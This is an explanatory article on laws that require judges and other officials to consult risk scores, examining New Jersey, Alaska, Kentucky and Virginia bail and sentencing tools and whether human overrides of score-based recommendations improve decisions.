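# When law compels officials and professionals to consult a risk score: does human oversight survive?

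## What a duty to consult involves, and how to test whether oversight survives

A risk score is a computed estimate of how likely a bad outcome is in a single case, such as a defendant missing a court date or a parent harming a child. It is given as a number or as a level (low, moderate or high). Some officials and professionals can choose whether to use a score. Others, in a number of courts, clinics, child welfare offices, job centres and police forces, have a duty to consult, which means that a law or an official rule requires them to consult a score before deciding but leaves the decision to them. The overseer is the person under this duty, who receives the score and holds the legal power to decide.

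The arrangement is based on the assumption that the overseer will catch the score's mistakes. Many rules on government algorithms share that assumption. Green (2022) surveyed 41 such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and found that most research counts against it. The scores are often simple. Many use no machine learning and are either checklists that add up points or regressions (formulas that statisticians fit to past cases).

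A New Jersey robbery case illustrates most of the elements of a duty to consult. In the early hours of November 6, 2016, a man in Newark told police that someone had robbed him of $25 and shot at him three times. Fingerprints on the man's car matched those of Hassan Travis, and the man later picked Travis out of a set of photographs. Prosecutors charged Travis with first-degree robbery, assault and weapons offences, and he turned himself in in June 2017. According to Chief Justice Rabner (2018) in *State v. Jonathan Mercedes*, an opinion that also covers Travis's appeal, a court officer then prepared a Public Safety Assessment, the scoring tool that New Jersey adopted for a bail reform that took effect in January 2017. Travis scored 1 out of 6, the lowest possible, for both the risk of missing court and the risk of committing a new crime, but the same document recommended that the court not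 release him.

The mismatch arises because the recommendation in New Jersey's document depends on the charge as well as the score. The score is a sum of points. Judge Simandle (2017), in *Holland v. Rosen*, a federal challenge to the reform, lists the points for the risk of missing court: one for a charge already pending, one for a prior conviction, one for a missed court date more than two years ago, two for a single missed date within the last two years and four for more than one. The total then converts to a scale of 1 to 6. None of these factors applied to Travis. The recommendation, meaning the action that policy attaches to a score, comes from a separate table, the Decision Making Framework. For certain charges, including first-degree robbery, the recommendation in that table is against release whatever the score.

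Three days after Travis surrendered, a judge ordered him detained. The judge cited the violence of the offence, the forensic evidence, Travis's lack of family obligations, his motive to flee, and the recommendation against release. A court rule at the time let judges treat such a recommendation as sufficient evidence for detention. An appeals court agreed with the judge. By the time the state's supreme court ruled, Travis had pleaded guilty to a lesser robbery charge, and Rabner declined to say whether the detention had been an abuse of discretion.

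A single case file cannot show whether the recommendation affected the judge's decision. The judge's other reasons might have been enough without it, or the judge might have put them together to justify what it recommended.

### How strong the duty can be

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) places decision systems at four points on a spectrum: no computed information, a prediction, a prediction with a recommendation, and a rule that dictates the outcome. Classifying legal duties requires a finer scale.

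| The score... | What the overseer must do |
|---|---|
| is available | Nothing |
| must be looked at | Open it or hear it |
| must be considered | Give it some weight among other facts |
| carries a recommendation | Weigh a proposed action as well as an estimate |
| sets a default | Act, or the proposed outcome takes effect |
| yields only to reasons | Explain any override, that is, any departure from the recommendation or change to the computed level |
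| binds | Carry out the result |

The order is approximate. A default that one click undoes may constrain people less than a recommendation that their supervisor reads. In practice, the constraint depends on how much time and paperwork an override takes and on the scrutiny, discipline and liability it can bring. The difference between a duty to look at a score and a duty to consider it is also hard to enforce, because a log can record that somebody opened a page but not how much weight they gave the score.

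Real laws tend to combine several rows of the table. In New Jersey the judge must consider both the score and the recommendation but need not follow either, and must explain a release order only if it departs from the recommendation. According to Simandle's account of the statute, a detention order always requires written findings and reasons. So the judge in Travis's case would have had to write something either way, and the duty to explain probably added little to the burden of disagreeing.

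The court rule that judge relied on pushed the recommendation further down the table. It stopped short of a default, because a judge still had to act, but it let the prosecution meet its burden with the recommendation alone. In March 2017 an appeals panel rejected the argument that a recommendation against release created a presumption the defendant had to rebut (*State of New Jersey v. C.W.*, opinion by Judge Sabatino, 2017). Rabner's opinion the following year rewrote the rule so that a recommendation against release based only on the type of charge can no longer justify detention by itself, unless the charge is murder or a crime that carries a life sentence.

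Alaska made the score binding for some defendants for about six months. From January 2018, judges had to release people with low scores without cash bail on many nonviolent misdemeanour charges, according to KTOO's *Judges regain discretion in setting cash bail for many misdemeanors* (2018). The state's public defender, Quinlan Steiner, defended the aim, saying judges had been keeping people in jail "simply because they were poor". The state representative Millett, in *Sponsor Statement House Bill 335*, objected that in certain circumstances the score alone determined release.

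The papers with Millett's bill show what information a judge in that position could not use. Alaska's tool was another points checklist, with up to eight points for the risk of missing court and a low rating for anyone with four or fewer. Federal security rules kept criminal records from other states out of the tool. The papers include a report by the television station KTVA, whose headline called a woman a "California felon". Prosecutors had charged her after a gunfight outside an Anchorage shopping mall, and she had missed two court dates since a mandatory release. In June 2018, the legislature gave judges back their choice over cash bail. The later wording in Justia's *2022 Alaska Statutes* (2022) is much weaker, requiring that a pretrial officer's recommendation to the court take the risk rating into account.

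Binding scores exist outside the courts too. In January 2016, the Arkansas Department of Human Services began using an assessment tool to set the hours of home care that disabled and frail elderly people receive under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. In an email quoted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, a federal official later told the state that it "may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours". Under such a rule, a nurse still fills in the assessment but has no oversight of the hours it sets.

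### Deference, disregard and what an overseer needs

An overseer who reads the file and reaches the same answer as the score has done the job. Automation deference means following a score because it is the score, including when the overseer's own information suggests that it is wrong. The opposite failing is disregard, which means setting aside a score that carries useful information for no good reason.

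Disregard has a price as well. The New Jersey Courts compared scores with what happened to defendants whom they charged between 2021 and 2023 and released before trial. Among people with the lowest score for new crime, between 10.9 and 13.0 percent picked up a new charge, depending on the year. Among people with the highest score the range was 58.2 to 66.2 percent. A judge who ignores a gap of that size will make avoidable mistakes. Still, at least a third of the highest scorers picked up no new charge during the period that the courts tracked, so there is room for a judge with better information to improve on the number. (The figures cover only people who went free, and judges may have released the more promising of the high scorers.)

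Both failings can occur in one decision. C.W., the defendant in Sabatino's case, was twenty and charged with attempting to sexually assault a child. He scored 1 for risk of missing court and 2 for risk of new crime, and the recommendation was against release. The trial judge formally overrode it and released him on conditions. But the judge appears to have relied on the low scores, which do not count juvenile history. C.W. had spent years in a juvenile facility after an earlier sexual offence and two probation violations. The statute also requires a specific explanation for rejecting the recommendation, and the appeals panel found none and sent the case back. If the panel read the decision correctly, the judge disregarded the recommendation while deferring to the scores.

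For oversight to survive a duty to consult, the overseer needs the legal power to override, information that the score lacks, enough time to use it, and the willingness to act on it. The resulting overrides also have to correct errors. Power is the easiest to check because it is set out in the statute. Information that the score lacks is often available. Sabatino lists what New Jersey's tool leaves out besides juvenile history: the facts of the present offence, the strength of the evidence, charges and convictions in other states, gang membership, drug dependence and mental illness. An overseer who has only the criminal record, which the score already reflects, has much less to add and may count the same fact twice.

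Time is more limited. New Jersey courts must make the initial release decision within 48 hours of the defendant's arrival in jail, and Albright says that bail decisions in general take minutes.

The case of Jonathan Mercedes, which Rabner's court decided together with Travis's, shows why power, information and willingness are still not enough, because a judge who has all three can depart from a score partly for mistaken reasons. Mercedes faced charges over a shooting and, separately, over heroin that police found in a car. On the drug charges he scored 5 for risk of missing court and 6 for risk of new crime. The trial judge "look[ed] behind the numbers" and saw that the scores were high largely because the tool had treated the shooting charges as already pending, although police had not yet arrested him for the shooting when the drug offence occurred. The judge discounted the scores and released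 him. Rabner agreed about the pending charges, but the trial judge had also counted two drug convictions as one, given little weight to nine missed court dates, and marked down the evidence because of doubts about an informant that belonged to a later stage of the case. The supreme court could not tell how these points had affected the result and sent the case back for reconsideration.

### Why the override rate misleads

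Counting how often people override recommendations is a poor test of oversight because it doesn't measure whether the overrides are correct. A low rate looks like rubber-stamping and a high one like independence, but either impression can be wrong. In an invented example, there are 1,000 cases, each with two possible decisions, and the recommendation is wrong in 100 of them. Overseer A overrides 200 cases at random. About a tenth of those recommendations were wrong, so A corrects about 20 errors and spoils about 180 good recommendations. Overseer B overrides 60 cases and is right in 50. Overseer C overrides 6 and is right every time.

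| Overseer | Overrides | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody overrides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A | 200 | 20 | 180 | 260 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 0 | 94 |

A has the highest override rate and does far worse than no overseer. C's overrides are all correct, but they catch few of the wrong recommendations. B is wrong in one override out of six but is the only overseer who reduces errors much. If an overseer overrides *n* cases and a share *p* of those overrides is right, the number of errors changes by *n*(1 − 2*p*). Overriding therefore reduces errors only when more than half of the overrides are right, and the size of the reduction also depends on *n*. A useful test needs both the share of wrong recommendations that the overseer catches (20 percent for A, 50 for B, 6 for C) and the share of overrides that are right, neither of which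 can be read from the override rate.

Court records make even the plain count unreliable. Brittan Holland, whose suit Simandle was deciding, scored 2 and 2 after an arrest for assault, but his assessment also included a flag for violence. The flag requires four points, and Simandle deduced that two came from a single earlier conviction for simple assault. Because of the flag, the recommendation was detention. The prosecutor asked for detention, then dropped the request when Holland agreed to home confinement and an ankle monitor. A tally of outcomes would count this as a release against the recommendation, although no judge had disagreed with it. The recommendation may well have influenced the outcome earlier, by giving Holland a reason to accept the deal.

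Other figures are easy to mistake for override rates. By Rabner's count, New Jersey judges denied 42.6 percent of the detention motions they heard in 2017. That figure measures how often judges refused prosecutors' requests, not how often they departed from a recommendation.

A harder problem is that ordinary records lack the information needed to fill in the last three columns of the table. The error is visible when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but as Albright points out, there is no way to learn whether a person the judge detained would have stayed out of trouble.

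### When overriding pays

Willingness is the requirement that a statute can undermine without touching anybody's legal powers. A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows how. Let *q* be the overseer's own probability that the recommendation is wrong. Let *F* be the blame for an error made by following it, *D* the blame for an error made by overriding it, and *k* the extra effort that an override takes. Following costs the overseer *qF* on average. Overriding costs (1 − *q*)*D* + *k*. Overriding is the cheaper course when

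(1 − *q*)*D* + *k* < *qF*, which rearranges to *q* > (*D* + *k*)/(*F* + *D*).

With equal blame and no extra effort (*F* = *D* = 1, *k* = 0), the threshold is 0.5, so the overseer overrides whenever the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. This also minimizes errors if both kinds of error are equally bad.

If blame for a mistaken override is three times as heavy and overriding takes a little paperwork, so that *D* = 3, *F* = 1 and *k* = 0.2, the threshold rises to 3.2/4, or 0.8. An overseer who is 70 percent sure that the recommendation is wrong will still follow it, to avoid blame and paperwork rather than out of trust in the machine. This would produce a record like C's, with few overrides, nearly all of them right, and most of the errors left uncorrected. If *k* is larger than *F*, the threshold exceeds 1, and the overseer follows the recommendation even when certain it is wrong.

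If the blame is reversed, with *F* = 3, *D* = 1 and *k* = 0, the threshold falls to 0.25. The overseer then rejects recommendations that are probably right, so blame can push people away from a score as well as towards it.

The model leaves out conscience. If the overseer also minds being wrong, by an amount *m* however the error came about, the threshold becomes (*D* + *m* + *k*)/(*F* + *D* + 2*m*). In the case where the threshold was 0.8, setting *m* = 4 lowers it to 0.6. The distribution of blame still affects the decisions of overseers who care about the result, but it affects them less.

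A score can also change *q*, either by informing the overseer or by impressing them, and the effect looks the same from outside. Albright, who works on bail decisions in Kentucky, distinguishes two channels: a recommendation may change what judges predict, or it may change the consequences they face for mistakes. Anecdotes illustrate the second channel in both directions. A Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal over low bail for a person who went on to kill, and part of the complaint was that the bail did not fit the risk assessment, which is an example of *D*. In the other direction, The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Product Liability for Risk Assessment Tool* (2019) reproduces a ruling in June Rodgers's suit against the foundation that developed the tool. Her son died in 2017, allegedly killed by a man whom a New Jersey court had released days earlier on the basis of a low score.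 The claim failed, partly because the judge had been free to reject the recommendation, but it suggests how a score can shift blame for a release away from the judge and so lower *F*.

In bail cases, *F* and *D* also depend on the recommendation. If it is for release, mistakenly following it may end in a crime that everyone hears about, while mistakenly overriding it jails someone who would have behaved, and nobody ever knows. *F* is then large and *D* small. If the recommendation is for detention, *F* is small and *D* large. A judge may therefore override release recommendations freely and detention recommendations hardly ever, and a single override rate would average the two. Some of what looks like deference could also be an improvement. If a release recommendation protects the judge enough to lower *F* from 3 to 1 while *D* stays at 1, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and the judge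 makes fewer mistakes by following the recommendation more often.

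## Kentucky: judges required to hear a risk level before setting bail

Kentucky judges had risk levels for years before the state attached a recommendation to them. Most places introduce the two together, so Kentucky gives researchers a chance to see what a recommendation adds to a score. The recommendation came with House Bill 463, a criminal justice law of about 150 pages passed after a decade of growth in the state's jails and prisons. The Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 463* page records final votes of 38 to 0 in the Senate and 96 to 1 in the House. The governor signed the bill in March 2011, and its bail provisions took effect on June 8.

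### The duty in the statute and on the telephone

As it stood in June 2011, the Kentucky Revised Statutes' section *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011) required courts to consider whether a defendant was likely to flee, miss trial or endanger the public. If the risk was low, the court "shall order" release, either on the defendant's own recognizance (a promise to return) or on an unsecured bond (a sum the defendant owes only after breaking the terms). If the risk was moderate, the same rule applied, but the court also had to consider adding conditions such as GPS monitoring or drug tests. The section had no rule for high risk.

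The duty to release, though worded as "shall," depended on the risk that the court itself found. A judge who thought that a low scorer would flee could find that the risk was not low, and the duty would not apply. The 2011 wording of this section did not mention a risk assessment. A companion section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes (2011) did, but it only required judges to consider the state supreme court's guidelines on supervising people whom the assessment rated moderate or high risk. An amendment that took effect on July 12, 2012 added the explicit duty to consult the assessment. Since then, under the Kentucky Revised Statutes, the court "shall consider the pretrial risk assessment" along with a list of other factors.

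Researchers nevertheless date the duty to June 2011, and bail decisions did change that month, more than a year before the explicit wording arrived. After an arrest, a pretrial officer interviewed the defendant, calculated the risk score and phoned a judge within 24 hours. Albright explains that the officer could mention the risk level on this call before June 2011 and had to mention it afterwards. From then on, if the level was low or moderate, the call also included a recommendation of release without money bail.

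Defendants were not on the calls, and no prosecutor had reviewed the charges. Albright listened to eight sample calls that were on the state's pretrial website in 2019. In these calls, officers gave the defendant's name and age, the risk information, the charges and an account of the incident that quoted the police report. So judges heard information that the score left out, but it reflected the police version of events.

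To override the recommendation, a judge had to give a reason, but a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough. In the previous section's threshold model, *k*, the effort of an override, was therefore close to zero. The bail section required a written order only if the judge denied a defendant the credit of $100 towards bail for each day in jail. Another section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes also required judges to document a refusal to release people on certain drug charges.

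### A checklist with twelve questions

The tool was the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment. The state's pretrial agency built it by fitting a regression to its own court records, then turned the result into a checklist that an officer could add up by hand. There was no machine learning in it. The version in use from March 18, 2011 had these items:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 |
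| Earlier conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| No verified local address for the past year | 2 |
| Warrant for missing court, or an earlier missed date on a felony or misdemeanour | 2 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 2 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
| Current charge is a class A, B or C felony | 1 |
| Earlier missed date on a criminal traffic violation | 1 |
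| Earlier felony conviction | 1 |
| Earlier conviction for a violent crime | 1 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. A defendant with a pending case, an old misdemeanour conviction, a missed court date and a history of drug abuse would score 13, a moderate risk, and be recommended for release without money bail. Another missed court date, for a traffic violation, would raise the score to 14, and the defendant would then be high risk and lose that recommendation.

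Judges heard only the risk level, which was the same for a total of 6 as for a total of 13. In Albright's data, judges grew steadily less lenient with low scorers as the hidden total rose from 0 to 5, probably because a clean record is obvious on a short call. Between 6 and 13 their leniency hardly varied, which suggests that the other facts on the call did not help them tell higher totals from lower ones within that range.

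The cut-off at 14 was a policy choice. About 90 percent of cases fell below it, but judges had released defendants without money bail in only 32 percent of those cases before the reform. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching existing practice would have covered only scores below 4. The legislature was asking judges to be far more lenient than they had been, so a high rate of overrides was likely however well the tool predicted risk.

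### A small rise in releases that faded

Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief for the American Constitution Society, found that the share of low and moderate risk defendants released before trial rose from 63 to 67 percent when the assessment became mandatory. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the share would have risen by 37 percentage points. Within a couple of years, the release rate had fallen below its level before the reform.

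The brief also found that the median judge granted release without money bail to 37 percent of low and moderate risk defendants, and so overrode the recommendation in almost two cases out of three. (The match with the 37 points above is a coincidence.) Some judges followed the recommendation more than 70 percent of the time and others almost never did. Differences between counties may account for part of that spread, but a defendant's chances evidently depended a good deal on which judge took the call.

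Stevenson's own study, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found a larger early effect. The Intercept (2020) reports that release without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the reform, and by more among people at low or moderate risk. More than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson told The Intercept that "judges were going back to their prior ways."

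The rises of 13 points and 4 points are compatible because they measure different things. When a judge drops the money requirement for a defendant who would have posted bail and gone home, release without bail goes up but the number of people in jail stays the same. Much of the new leniency probably went to such defendants.

The bail decision determines whether defendants who can't pay wait for trial in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White, whom police in Fayette County arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White did not have, so he spent 83 days in jail before trial.

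### Separating the recommendation from the score

The reform changed several things at once, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show the recommendation's effect. Albright tried to isolate that effect using about 131,000 first bail decisions by district judges between March 18, 2011 and June 30, 2013, when the scoring rules did not change. The same law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which would have altered the mix of people in jail, so Albright excluded those offences. The court records held only the risk levels, so Albright used the underlying facts to reconstruct each defendant's points, which the judges had not seen.

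One differences-in-differences comparison sets low and moderate risk cases, which gained a recommendation in June 2011, against high risk cases, which did not. "Lenient bail", Albright's term for release with no money required, rose by 15 percentage points from 31 percent among low and moderate risk cases, a relative increase of about 50 percent. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13 and ranged from 10 to 20 points. High risk cases showed no similar increase, though they should have if something else had made all judges more lenient that summer.

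The other comparison is between defendants just below and just above the cut-off. Defendants with 13 points and defendants with 14 pose almost the same risk, but after the reform only those with 13 came with a recommendation. Lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the line than just above it. The recommendation explains only part of that gap, because the label also changes from moderate to high at the line, and people just above it more often have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the reform, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points, so subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Judges gave lenient bail to 16 percent of people with 14 points, so 6.2 percentage points is an increase of roughly 40 percent.

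Both estimates are too high if some judges had not been hearing the risk level before June 2011. For those judges, the reform introduced a score and a recommendation in the same call, and the comparisons credit the whole change to the recommendation. This is why Albright treats the 50 percent figure as an upper bound. (The reasoning takes for granted that hearing "low" or "moderate" makes a judge more lenient than hearing no level.)

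To correct for this, Albright needed the share of calls that had already included the level. No record of that share exists, but it can be estimated from the cutoff between 5 and 6 points, where the label changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same. Crossing that cutoff changed the rate of lenient bail by 7.9 percentage points before the reform and by 9.9 after it, when every judge had to hear the level. If judges who heard the level reacted to it equally in both periods, they heard it in 7.9/9.9, or about 80 percent, of the earlier calls.

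The rest is arithmetic. Let *R* be the effect of the recommendation and *L* the effect of the label "moderate" in place of "high", both in percentage points. A fifth of the earlier calls lacked the label, so the 6.2 points contain *R* plus a fifth of *L*:

*R* = 6.2 − 0.2*L*

*L* cannot be below zero if a milder label never makes judges harsher. Nor can it exceed 8.1, because the old gap of 6.5 points included 80 percent of *L*, and 6.5/0.8 is 8.1. *R* therefore lies between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the cut-off. The figure to set beside it is the uncorrected 40 percent for the same defendants. The 50 percent describes all low and moderate risk cases. (McKay, working from an earlier draft, gives 50 percent for people just below the cut-off.)

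The lower bound is uncertain because the difference between 7.9 and 9.9 is not statistically significant and the earlier figure comes from less than three months of cases. If judges had heard the level in 60 percent of the earlier calls instead of 80, the same formula would give a lower bound of about 1.9 points.

Albright's other check, which does not depend on the formula, looks at the roughly 7 percent of cases with a misdemeanour charge and a score of zero, meaning no convictions, no pending case and no missed court dates. Judges can see that such defendants are low risk without a checklist, so hearing the level for the first time should have changed very little. Lenient bail still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66 percent. New information about risk is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. Before the reform, judges had required money from or detained about a third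 of these defendants, who had the cleanest records in the system.

### Blame as the explanation

Albright's explanation starts from the lopsided blame for bail mistakes: a release that goes wrong is public, while a needless detention stays hidden. In the model, misconduct after lenient bail costs the judge something, and so does detention after harsh bail. Misconduct after harsh bail costs nothing, since it makes strictness look justified. The judge therefore chooses harsh bail when

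*P*(misconduct) × *c*(misconduct) > *P*(detention) × *c*(detention),

where *P*(misconduct) is the judge's estimate of the chance of misconduct under lenient bail, *P*(detention) is the chance that harsh bail keeps the person in jail, and each *c* is the cost of that outcome to the judge.

A recommendation can change a judge's decision without changing the judge's estimate of the risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that requiring money bail leads to detention half the time, and that the judge gives detention a weight of 1 and misconduct a weight of 10. The judge will then require money bail from anyone whose chance of misconduct is above 5 percent. A recommendation of release lets the judge shift some of the blame for any misconduct to the legislature. If that halves the weight of misconduct to 5, the threshold rises to 10 percent, and a defendant with an 8 percent chance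 of misconduct is now released without paying.

The recommendation to release defendants without money bail had a large effect in Kentucky, even though judges already knew that the risk was low or moderate. In this setting, that counts heavily against the rival theory that recommendations affect decisions only by informing judges of the risk.

More than one explanation remains possible. Albright discusses *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), a theoretical paper by McLaughlin and Spiess in which a recommendation can directly change a decision-maker's preferences, not only their beliefs. For instance, a judge might feel that a mistake is worse when it goes against the recommendation, even if nobody else ever learns of it. Researchers cannot use bail records to distinguish this from fear of public blame, because either would make judges more lenient without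 changing their view of the defendant. Albright draws a practical lesson from the paper that a recommendation can pull judges towards the legislature's view when the two disagree about which errors matter most, and this holds under either explanation.

Simple obedience to the law would also fit the data. The statute said that courts "shall" release these defendants, and some judges may have complied because they saw that as their job. The requirement to state a reason was also introduced with the recommendation, and having to say even two words may discourage a judge who has no particular reason to give. Or the recommendation may have given judges a different kind of information. Risk levels are relative, so a judge can't learn from the word "moderate" how many such defendants miss court. By recommending their release, the legislature implied that the number was tolerable. The cases with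 no risk factors are evidence against this last explanation, but not against the other two.

Albright inferred blame from the pattern of decisions, without measuring it directly, and supported the inference with anecdotes, including press reports that New York City judges routinely said in court that the law had forced them to release people. Albright put the claim cautiously to McKay, saying that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". The paper does not compare judges close to re-election with judges who had years left to serve, which would be a more direct test.

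Evidence from elsewhere partly supports this idea. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, found that judges cited scores selectively in pretrial hearings, in part to cope with public scrutiny. But they used them to justify punitive decisions, whereas Kentucky's recommendation would have protected lenient ones. If judges can choose when to mention a score, how much it protects them may depend on what they already wanted to do.

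### How a recommendation can work and still lose most of the time

The figures from Kentucky seem to conflict until one lines up what each of them counts.

| Measure | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and moderate risk defendants who got out of jail | 63% | 67% | Stevenson and Doleac |
| Low and moderate risk cases with lenient bail | 31% | about 46% | Albright |
| Lenient bail at a score of 0 | 60% | about 75% | Albright |
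| Lenient bail at a score of 13 | 18% | about 28% | Albright |
| Median judge's rate of release without money bail | | 37% | Stevenson and Doleac |

(The "after" figures for Albright add the estimated effect to the starting rate.)

In the two years after the reform, the recommendation changed the outcome in roughly 15 of every 100 cases where judges received it, and judges overrode it in about 54. Both numbers are large because judges' decisions before the reform were so far from what the legislature wanted. An evaluator would conclude from the override rate alone that judges ignored the recommendation, but might conclude from Albright's 30 to 40 percent alone that it determined their decisions.

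Judges overrode about a quarter of the recommendations for people with no points and more than 70 percent of those for people with 13 points. They became more lenient at every score but still treated higher scorers more strictly, as one would expect if they accepted much of the tool's ranking but rejected the legislature's cut-off. Most of these overrides look like policy disagreements, with judges wanting more caution than the legislature did, and few need to be explained as corrections of mistaken scores.

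Neither Albright nor Stevenson and Doleac compared the overrides with what defendants later did, so their studies don't show whether the overrides were good decisions. For the same reason, the extra leniency does not prove automation deference. A judge who stopped demanding money from first-time misdemeanour defendants because the legislature said so was following a recommendation for its own sake, but was probably also making a better decision. To detect deference, a researcher needs recommendations known to be wrong. Albright cites one study of that kind, by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), on the older practice of using sentencing guidelines. Officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence, and errors in both directions carried through into the sentences judges imposed.

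The fading is harder to explain by blame alone, since the legislature's recommendation remained in law, along with whatever cover it gave judges. Perhaps judges found that it gave them little protection. Stevenson and Doleac suggested that mandatory scores could in theory give judges "political cover" for leniency, but they put more weight on elections, which Kentucky's judges must win to keep their posts. The brief contrasts Kentucky with New Jersey, where governors who supported the reform appointed the judges and jail populations fell sharply. Albright's data end in June 2013, immediately before the tool changed, so they can't show how long the effect of the recommendation itself lasted.

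### The law and the tool since 2013

In July 2013 Kentucky replaced its checklist with the Public Safety Assessment, the points tool that New Jersey later adopted. As of January 2025, the bail section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes does not name a tool, but the statutes still require courts to consider the risk assessment of any defendant whom pretrial officers can interview and identify. They also still provide that defendants at low or moderate risk "shall" be released without posting money.

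Some defendants can be released largely on the basis of their score, without a judge having to decide on the release or answer for it. Adams Attorneys, a law firm, describes an Administrative Release Program that uses a combined score from 2 to 12, with 2 to 5 counting as low risk, 6 to 9 as moderate and 10 or more as high. People who face nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanours or lesser violations and score between 2 and 7 are eligible, with some exclusions, for automatic release before they first appear in court.

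The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to pretrial release* (2025), a bill from the 2026 session, would go much further. A pretrial officer would release most low and moderate risk defendants charged with misdemeanours or the lowest class of felony, subject to a long list of excepted offences. For more serious felonies that are neither violent nor sexual, the court would have to release low and moderate risk defendants, though it could hold a moderate risk defendant for a detention hearing if the charge was on a list of offences that call for closer scrutiny. The bill would also delete the sentence that tells judges to assess risk themselves, and would assign that task to the tool. A judge could then no longer avoid the duty to release by finding a higher risk than the tool did. For violent and sexual charges, judges would keep more discretion, but they would need clear and convincing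 evidence and written reasons to detain anyone until trial.

The bill, Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 327* (2026), went to the House Judiciary Committee on January 20, 2026, the last action on its record. A similar proposal died in committee in 2019, according to LegiScan's *KY HB467* (2019). Another 2026 bill would require people in custody to prove citizenship or lawful presence before release. Failure to do so would become a factor in the pretrial risk assessment, according to BillTrack50's summary (2026). The Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 76* (2026) page shows that this bill reached the same committee on January 14 and had gone no further by July 20.

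## Other courts and immigration detention: how often and how well officials override

Virginia brought a risk score into felony sentencing in July 2002, nine years before Kentucky's bail reform, and attached a recommendation to it from the start. The score was meant to free prison beds after the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime in 1994. The legislature told a new sentencing commission to find the least risky 25 percent of drug and property offenders heading for prison or jail, so that judges could give them some other punishment.

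### Virginia: a recommendation that costs nothing to ignore

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes Virginia's tool as a checklist with weighted points. The commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders to see which facts were associated with a new felony conviction within three years of returning to the community. The 2002 version counted the type of offence, criminal record, recent arrests, age, sex, employment and marital status. A 2013 revision dropped employment and marital status. After a conviction, a probation officer or prosecutor adds up the points and, if the total is below the cut-off, ticks a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". For someone facing prison, the alternative can be probation or a shorter term in a local jail. The box is on the cover sheet, under the sentence range that the state's guidelines propose,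 but a judge has to look in the pages behind it to find the score.

The Code of Virginia's *Use of discretionary sentencing guidelines* requires judges to review and consider the guidelines, state on the record that they have done so, and file a written explanation for any sentence outside the proposed range. A later subsection greatly weakens these duties by providing that a judge's failure to follow them "shall not be reviewable on appeal".

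Judges do not have to explain rejecting the risk recommendation. According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), a judge complies with the guidelines by giving a recommended offender either an alternative or the ordinary term, so overriding the recommendation takes practically no extra effort. The recommendation does make leniency easier, since without it a judge who wanted probation for the same offender would have to write down a reason. Since 2009, the legislature has formally considered judges' compliance with the guidelines when deciding whether to reappoint them, but ignoring the recommendation does not count against them there either.

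In their earlier brief, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges diverted 34 percent of eligible offenders before the tool went statewide and 33 percent afterwards. If judges had followed every recommendation, the diversion rate could have risen by as much as a quarter. The median judge diverted only about 40 percent of the people the tool recommended for diversion, the strictest around 20 percent and the most lenient almost 70 percent. Later counts are a little higher. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) reports 42.2 percent for the 2016 fiscal year, with individual judges ranging from 7 to 85 percent, and the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission reports 49.3 percent for 2025.

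Judges evidently did look at the box, even though the diversion rate did not change. Stevenson and Doleac found that offenders just below the cut-off, who received the recommendation, were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than offenders just above it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Judges had become more lenient with low scorers and harsher with high scorers, and the two changes cancelled out.

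This exchange ought to have reduced crime if the score contained information about risk that judges lacked. The study found no robust evidence of a fall in reoffending, and judges seemed to use the score less as the years went by. Part of the reason is that the tool gives young offenders more points because they reoffend more, while judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. In the study's simulations, following every recommendation would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. The actual rise was 4 points.

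Whether those overrides were mistakes depends on the purpose of sentencing. A judge who considers a twenty-year-old less blameworthy can fully believe the score and still reject the action that goes with it. Other overrides had practical causes. Garrett and Monahan surveyed all 161 of the state's circuit judges, and 85 responded. Eight in ten accepted that the risk of reoffending should count when they sentence drug and property offenders, but a strong majority said their area lacked adequate alternatives to imprisonment. Diversion was also low in many of the most populous counties, so a shortage of programmes is unlikely to be the only cause. One judge admitted paying very little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." Judges had received almost no training on the tool.

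Judges did not make all of these decisions themselves. About 90 percent of cases under the guidelines end in a guilty plea, and prosecutors and defence lawyers often agree on the sentence beforehand, with the worksheet already available to them. A judge can reject the deal, but the record of judges' overrides in Virginia partly reflects what prosecutors offered.

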